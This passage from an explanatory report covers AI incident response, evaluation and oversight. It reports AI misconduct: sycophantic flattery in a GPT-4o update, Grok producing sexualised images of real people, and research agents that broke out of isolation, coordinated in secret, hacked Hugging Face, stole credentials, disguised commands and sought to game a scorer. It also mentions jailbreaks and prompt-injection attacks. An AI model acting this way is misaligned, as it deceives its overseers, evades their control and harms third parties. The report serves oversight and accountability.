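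OpenAI also redirects some sensitive conversations to models it considers better at handling them. This can help when a user has chosen an older model, but only if software recognises the distress. For adults, OpenAI planned to add the trusted contact described earlier.

OpenAI trained an updated version of GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians and reported the results in October 2025. Clinicians compared its answers with those of the older GPT-4o, while automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5.

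| Subject | Reduction in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The model improved on every measure, but the two columns can't be compared directly because they use different graders and different older models. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations for the tests, so the 91% doesn't mean ChatGPT failed 9% of all suicidal users.

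The clinicians' grades are the better evidence of quality, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, as even experts often disagree about what to say to a suicidal person. OpenAI selected the clinicians, wrote the standards with them and published the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's later tests provide an outside check, and their finding on missed referrals suggests that good results on a company's own tests don't guarantee reliable help.

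None of these tests measured what happened to users afterwards. Psychiatrists can approve of a response that doesn't persuade anyone to call a hotline. OpenAI could study the effects on users by asking those who consent whether they had contacted someone, or by working with crisis services to compare different responses.

### Child sexual abuse material

Developers can't legally test their safeguards against child sexual abuse material by trying to make their own models produce abusive images. US law prohibits creating or possessing the material even for testing, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains.

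OpenAI compares the hashes of uploaded files with those of known abuse images, including a library maintained by Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. In 2025 it also used a Thorn classifier to find uncatalogued abuse images. Some users upload abusive images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail, while others include them in sexual role-play. Checking only the images ChatGPT produces would miss both uses.

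US law requires providers that learn of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. Large providers that knowingly fail to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones. But the law doesn't require providers to search for the material, so a company that doesn't look for it may have little to report.

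OpenAI does search, and its reports have increased sharply.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

From the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, reports rose 79-fold, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold. Part of the rise in reports therefore came from each one containing less content, about one piece on average in 2025 compared with more than three in 2024. OpenAI attributed the increase to more staff capacity for reviewing cases, new features that accepted images, and a growing number of users.

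Reports rose by another 69% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. More people used ChatGPT, so the number would probably have risen even if abuse had not become more common among users. Better detection would also increase the number. To separate these causes, OpenAI could publish the number of reports per million uploaded images and say how many came from matches to known files and how many from the classifier.

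In November 2026, OpenAI announced an image classifier that it offers free to vetted organisations. The classifier also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. This could help investigators prioritise images in which a real child may need rescuing, although AI-generated images can also depict real children.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) lists the tool's results at three early partners. At fal, which hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the tool caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared across companies.

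OpenAI also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signs of child exploitation. Without such sharing, a person banned by one company can start again on another's service. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that deployers link every upload to a user and give people a visible way to report abuse. OpenAI tells deployers when their users try to upload or generate abuse material, and may ban a deployer that repeatedly fails to act.

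The ChatGPT warnings introduced at the same time are meant to change behaviour before someone commits a more serious offence. They explain the consequences of seeking abusive material, and ChatGPT removes the conversation. Users can still get specialist help while their account is suspended. OpenAI designed the warnings with advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works with people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour.

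Some evidence suggests that this can work. In a trial on Pornhub's British site, a warning and a chatbot directed people who searched for abuse material to the charity's helpline. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that such searches decreased during the trial, and that most people who saw a warning did not search for the material again in the same session. Some may have looked for it elsewhere, which the site's data couldn't show.

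## Responding when the system itself causes harm

Companies can warn or suspend users, but sometimes their own system is at fault. An update can make a chatbot give worse advice, a filter can stop working, or an agent can break into another company's computers. Staff then use incident response, a procedure engineers developed for outages and hacking. The usual steps are to detect the problem, rate its severity, contain it, roll back or restrict the system, tell the people and authorities affected, find the cause, and change the process that allowed the problem.

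### Detecting the fault

Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, an alert can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Whoever receives the alert decides whether to pass it on. That person may be a support worker who sees one strange conversation and doesn't know colleagues have seen others like it, so a common failure is to close related complaints separately.

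Complaints matter more for AI than for most software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

This was partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. Another reason is that a monitor can count failed requests much more easily than it can detect a fluent but wrong answer. Among the serious incidents the researchers studied closely, 10.7% involved poor answers and another 3.8% involved content filters that let harmful material through or blocked harmless requests.

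The complaints were also fairly reliable. About 6.6% of the incidents people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those the monitors raised. However, staff resolved human reports more slowly and had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with 9.3% of automated ones. Automated alerts often came with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide, which complaints usually lacked.

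A company should treat its complaint channel as part of its detection system. With the user's permission, a complaint form could attach the conversation and the model's version so an engineer can reproduce the fault. Someone needs to group similar complaints and have the authority to declare an incident. The channel should also be open to people without an account, because a woman whose photograph a stranger altered with the product may never have used it herself.

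The 38.3% figure comes from one company, and most of the serious incidents involved slow or failed services, not injuries. Monitoring has probably improved since early 2024. Still, monitors are best at detecting outages, so people may well be the first to report an even larger share of harmful answers.

### From a severity rating to a lasting fix

An engineer on call usually makes the first severity rating, which determines who else gets involved and how fast. Scales designed for outages count failed requests and affected customers. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusions but has no technical failures, the incident would get a low rating on such a scale. Chen and colleagues found that low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, so a low rating can also stay in place for a long time.

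Next, the person leading the response contains the problem, for instance by switching off a feature, even if nobody knows the cause yet. This often goes wrong when staff aren't sure who is allowed to stop a popular product or an expensive training run, because they lose hours finding someone willing to decide.

Product managers then choose between a rollback and a restriction. A rollback is quick if the company has kept a good earlier version, but it doesn't fix a fault that the earlier version also has. A restriction keeps the product running but may leave other ways to cause the same harm. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents at Microsoft, yet engineers resolved only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They used rollbacks for 15.2% and improvised fixes for 22.4%. Postponing the code fix is sensible in an emergency, provided someone returns to the bug afterwards.

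Lawyers work out which authorities the company must inform within the legal deadlines described earlier, while executives usually decide what to tell the public. Executives are often tempted to wait until they understand everything, but until the people affected are told, they won't know to change their passwords, save evidence or look for help.

Engineers and safety researchers investigate the cause. One symptom can have several causes. At Microsoft, gibberish answers sometimes came from faulty graphics processors rather than the model. Incidents involving agents are harder to investigate because investigators need to know what the agent was reasoning about and which pages it had visited. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident reports generally leave out this sensitive information. Investigators can also stop too early, at the first explanation that fits.

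Senior managers have to approve changes to the process, because these cost money or delay launches. Once the emergency is over, a company can easily fix the exact fault and leave the conditions that produced it. OpenAI's plan calls for a written retrospective only "if needed".

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

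A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released. It did well in automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and didn't name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

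OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The user trial probably had the same weakness as that reward. People tend to approve of agreeable answers, so a trial that measures approval is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to be too agreeable.

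The release reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched the early reactions and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, about three days after the release began, it reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good report on an outage.

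OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said problems such as deception or an unreliable personality could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes go further than the rollback, which only restored an older model with more balanced answers. But OpenAI didn't say who had decided to launch the update, or who could now block a launch against the product team's wishes.

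### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs both. Grok edited pictures of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

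The images were easy to detect because they were public and the victims complained. There had also been a warning in August 2025, when a reporter at The Verge found that Grok's "spicy" video setting produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

xAI's leaders at first treated the problem mainly as misconduct by users. On 2 January, Grok's account posted that there had been lapses in its safeguards and that a fix was urgent. But a chatbot wrote that post in reply to a user, so it is poor evidence of what the company's staff were doing. Musk wrote the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

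X first restricted Grok on 9 January, about two weeks after the images began to spread, by limiting its image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Other people could still use the separate Grok app and website. The British government objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. It also promised to block such images where they were illegal.

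By then several governments had acted. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, the day of X's broader restriction, and demanded two days later that xAI stop producing the images. The European Commission followed on 26 January. The order of events suggests that xAI responded more to pressure from governments than to victims' complaints, although dates alone can't prove it.

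The restrictions didn't fully work. In early February, Reuters reported that its journalists could still get sexualised images of colleagues from Grok, even after telling it that the people in the photographs had not consented. Software can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented, so refusing to sexualise any real person's picture is more reliable. X's rule of 14 January came close to this, but it applied to only one of several ways of using Grok.

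### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. A response plan limited to released products would not have covered this incident.

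The timestamps below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents, which are supposed to be isolated from one another |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage caused by the agents, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings the repaired service online, and tests later resume |
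| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by unknown AI agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
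| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's first failure was not passing on a warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. They therefore treated the outage as a security fault in one service. The repair happened to erase the messages, but the agents were back on the internet within two days.

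Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion before the company responsible did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, instead. Hugging Face also informed the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

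OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after its own alert. In that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an OpenAI storage service. OpenAI blocked the tests completely on 20 July and reported shutting down all work with the research model and related models by 23 July. However, it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

**Disclosure.** OpenAI (2026) quickly admitted its role, a day after making the connection, but its first statement left a lot out. The Record noted that it didn't say what data the agents had reached or how long they had access. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report a week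 after OpenAI's admission, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

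In its July statement, OpenAI said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded from the investigation that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answers but believed that the scorer would reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI confirmed that its version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the agents' effort couldn't have improved their scores.

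Hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing the systems around it.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said it had marked any removals that were important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It didn't examine how OpenAI had responded to the incident or whether the planned fixes were adequate. It also admitted that its judgement in drafting the report had been affected by worries about discouraging other companies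 from inviting outsiders, though it stood by its conclusions.

The agents' deception made it harder to find the causes. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that the agents had disguised what some of their commands did, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both may be right if the logs accurately recorded the disguised commands.

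OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. New training exercises reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting instructions from strangers.

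OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had tuned the monitors using knowledge of the incident. The escape of another agent on 20 September, described earlier, was a fairer test. Monitors detected it far sooner than they had the July agents, but OpenAI took much longer than 30 minutes to stop the job, which exceeds its new limit if the alert belonged to the most severe class.

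### Speed, candour and causes

| | GPT-4o | Grok | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From first harm to first restriction | About 3 days | About 2 weeks | 8½ days |
| Main source of delay | Waiting for evidence | Deciding to act | Noticing the problem |
| Company's explanation | Detailed, 8 days after the release began | Short statements in January | Brief at first, detailed after 46 days |
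| Did the fix reach the cause? | Partly: new tests and launch rules | Little: limits on some uses | Partly: better monitoring, with changes to training still unproven |

OpenAI acted fastest on GPT-4o, when it had an earlier version ready and millions of users who could report the problem. In the Hugging Face case it had neither advantage, since the public was not using the research model. xAI's delay is harder to excuse, because the images were publicly visible and the company could have switched off photo editing on the first day while it worked on a narrower rule.

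OpenAI's two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face incident are unusually candid about its mistakes, including warnings it failed to act on. But on 4 September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described the events as closely parallel to those that led to the July break-in. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed them, and Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

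### Near misses

The agents' messages in May were a near miss, an event that could have led to serious harm but didn't. If OpenAI had investigated them fully, it might have prevented the break-in two months later. Companies have few reasons to record near misses. Nobody complains when no harm has been done, and an employee who reports one may be admitting a mistake. A written record could also embarrass the company or help someone sue it.

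The law doesn't fill this gap, because most of the legal definitions described earlier require actual harm. The Next Web noted that a wiki full of agents' messages didn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breach and serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have them. Near misses are also hard to define. Models take small forbidden shortcuts all the time in training, and a company that recorded every one would have trouble finding the important cases.

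The aviation industry learned from a crash that near misses are worth reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

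The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns with the industry. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the total doesn't show how often each kind of mistake happens, but even one report can reveal a hazard.

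OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of its models acting against its intentions, and describes six from the previous six months. The company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Other developers can learn from the published cases, as TWA could have learned from United. But the scheme is voluntary and OpenAI runs it, whereas a pilot reports to a separate agency.

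Copying aviation's system would not be simple. Once NASA has removed an airline's name from a report, the airline is hard to identify because there are hundreds of others. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a description of an unusual failure could easily identify the one responsible. Protection from penalties for honest and prompt reports may therefore matter more in AI than anonymity.

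## Letting outsiders test and inspect the work

Outsiders can check a company's report of its own failures only if they can see some of the evidence. The table lists the ways they get access, from the least access to the most.

| Who looks | What they can see | Who pays | Who can hold back the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users who report problems | Their own conversations | Nobody | Nobody |
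| Researchers seeking rewards | The public product, or a test version of its safeguards | The company, for each flaw it accepts | The company, through the programme's rules |
| Hired testers | Unreleased models, sometimes with fewer refusals | The company | The company, through a confidentiality agreement |
| Government institutes | Unreleased models and some details of safeguards | Taxpayers | Depends on a voluntary agreement with the company |
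| Independent evaluators | Unreleased models, sometimes with their raw reasoning and internal documents | Donors or the company | The company, for non-public information |
| Embedded assessors | Selected internal systems, records and staff | Varies | The company, for confidential information |

Users have the least access, but they can publish what they find without anyone's permission, and their complaints exposed the sexualised images that Grok produced. They can't tell how common a fault is because they see only their own conversations.

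### Rewards for reported flaws

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws instead of selling or exploiting them. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Google started a separate programme for its AI products that October, with rewards of up to $30,000 including bonuses. It covers attacks such as a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant unlock someone's front door.

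Companies pay less for harmful outputs than for security holes, and they pay for fewer kinds. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past their safeguards against biological or similar weapons. Anthropic also ran a week-long public challenge in February 2025 and paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Criminals and governments also buy security holes, so companies have to offer enough to compete with them. The difference in price therefore doesn't prove that companies care less about weapons than about hacking.

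Reports of most other harmful answers earn no reward. Google's programme excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report bad content through the product's feedback button. In March 2026 OpenAI added a programme for safety problems such as hijacked agents, but excluded ordinary jailbreaks. One practical reason for these limits is that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and anyone could collect thousands of slightly bad answers and claim a reward for each. But while companies pay researchers who find a leaky login page, they may pay nothing to one who shows that a chatbot reliably encourages teenagers to starve themselves.

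### Hired testers and government institutes

AI companies hire outsiders to test models before public release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes asking biology specialists to work through their own scenarios and rate how much a model would help a novice. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models. It says payment never depends on the result, but testers who want to be hired again still have some reason to please the company.

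Government institutes don't have that worry, and they can bring expertise that a company lacks. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked on testing with both institutes, as well as with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

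OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) shows what such testing can find. CAISI discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could, about half the time, take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These results are valuable, but the agreements are voluntary and a company could end them.

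### Independent evaluators

The terms of access can vary widely, as METR's work in 2026 shows. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought. METR found that its measurement of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. But METR (2026) disclosed in its opening note that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post about the test, so readers can't know whether those teams changed anything important.

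In an earlier exercise, in February and March, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could include. Reviewing whole companies at regular intervals, instead of one model at its launch, makes it harder for a developer to avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal.

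Evaluators can assess a company's argument as well as its model. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail, and said that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A company would rather not see this kind of criticism made public, so its publication is some evidence that METR can speak freely.

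### Working inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested a finished or nearly finished model over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and a tester can't examine those procedures through a model's public interface.

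An embedded assessor works with the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already do this in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The first such assessment of an AI developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second was METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

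In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

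OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as pilots.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
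| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, may follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices. Depending on the task, they may see model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Its staff will be able to use at least one internal-only model and examine many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

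If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly.

Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

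**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocol requires assessors to disclose conflicts and includes cooling-off periods, which generally restrict where people can work after an assignment so that they don't take a developer's secrets to a competitor. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

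OpenAI reads Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The protocol also provides for a responsible disclosure period, a delay that lets a developer fix a weakness before attackers read about it. OpenAI had asked for this in September, when it published seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a manager ignored a warning.

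### How far to trust the results

Transluce has the right to report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These rights add considerably to their credibility. They don't let either organisation force OpenAI to reveal anything, but they make it harder for the company to present a narrow assessment as a thorough one. Apollo's terms also rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

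OpenAI controls what the assessors can examine and which Transluce staff examine it. It also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. Goodfire has a different role, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience.

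These limits matter much more when an assessor finds nothing. If Transluce shows that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of deception, the finding holds even if Transluce saw little else. If Transluce reports no problems, readers have to ask whether the material OpenAI withheld would have revealed some. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior.

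Other researchers argue that the programme breaks Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to contact them.

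OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, but agrees that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

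Charnock and colleagues propose stricter terms, under which assessors would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and get whatever they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. The developer would then publish its response to their recommendations. Legislators can also require companies to bring in outsiders. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though the auditor checks only compliance with that legislation.

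### Why companies limit access

Companies' most convincing reason for limiting outside access is security. Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors. Tests can also go wrong. Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents* describes two outside tests of hacking ability in which the models' activity went beyond the intended environment. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work is safer than sending sensitive material to a remote tester, because the developer can supervise the assessors and limit what they take away.

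Trade secrets are harder to protect when assessors work on site, since they may come across plans unrelated to the assignment. Vetting, separate work areas and cooling-off periods reduce the risk but don't remove it, and the company bears the loss if a secret leaks. A company may also fear that assessors will find something embarrassing or illegal. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle publication and legal demands for documents, but an embarrassing finding would hurt the company under any procedure, and the public has the most to gain from such findings.

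User privacy limits outsiders' access to real conversations, which may contain medical or legal details. Privacy is a weaker reason to restrict the work planned at OpenAI, which mostly concerns training, tests and the company's own use of its models. But it would be the main obstacle to an outside check on bans or police referrals. For such a check, an assessor could examine a random sample of cases on the company's computers after staff had removed names, and publish only error rates.

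### What companies tell one another

Competitors also see some of each other's problems. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information:

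- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data;
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into or manipulate models;
- capabilities of concern, such as new evidence that a model could help with biological weapons or hacking.

Sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve safety and security. It gives no count of exchanges and no example of a safeguard that a company changed as a result. The agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether or how members enforce it, as a contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* observed.

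The best-known use of the information-sharing agreement is to protect the companies' own business. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the business blog *Frontier Model Forum*. The agreement also leaves out xAI, Mistral, every Chinese developer and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing. Competitors have reason to be careful, since exchanging information can raise antitrust questions.

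### Staff who raise concerns

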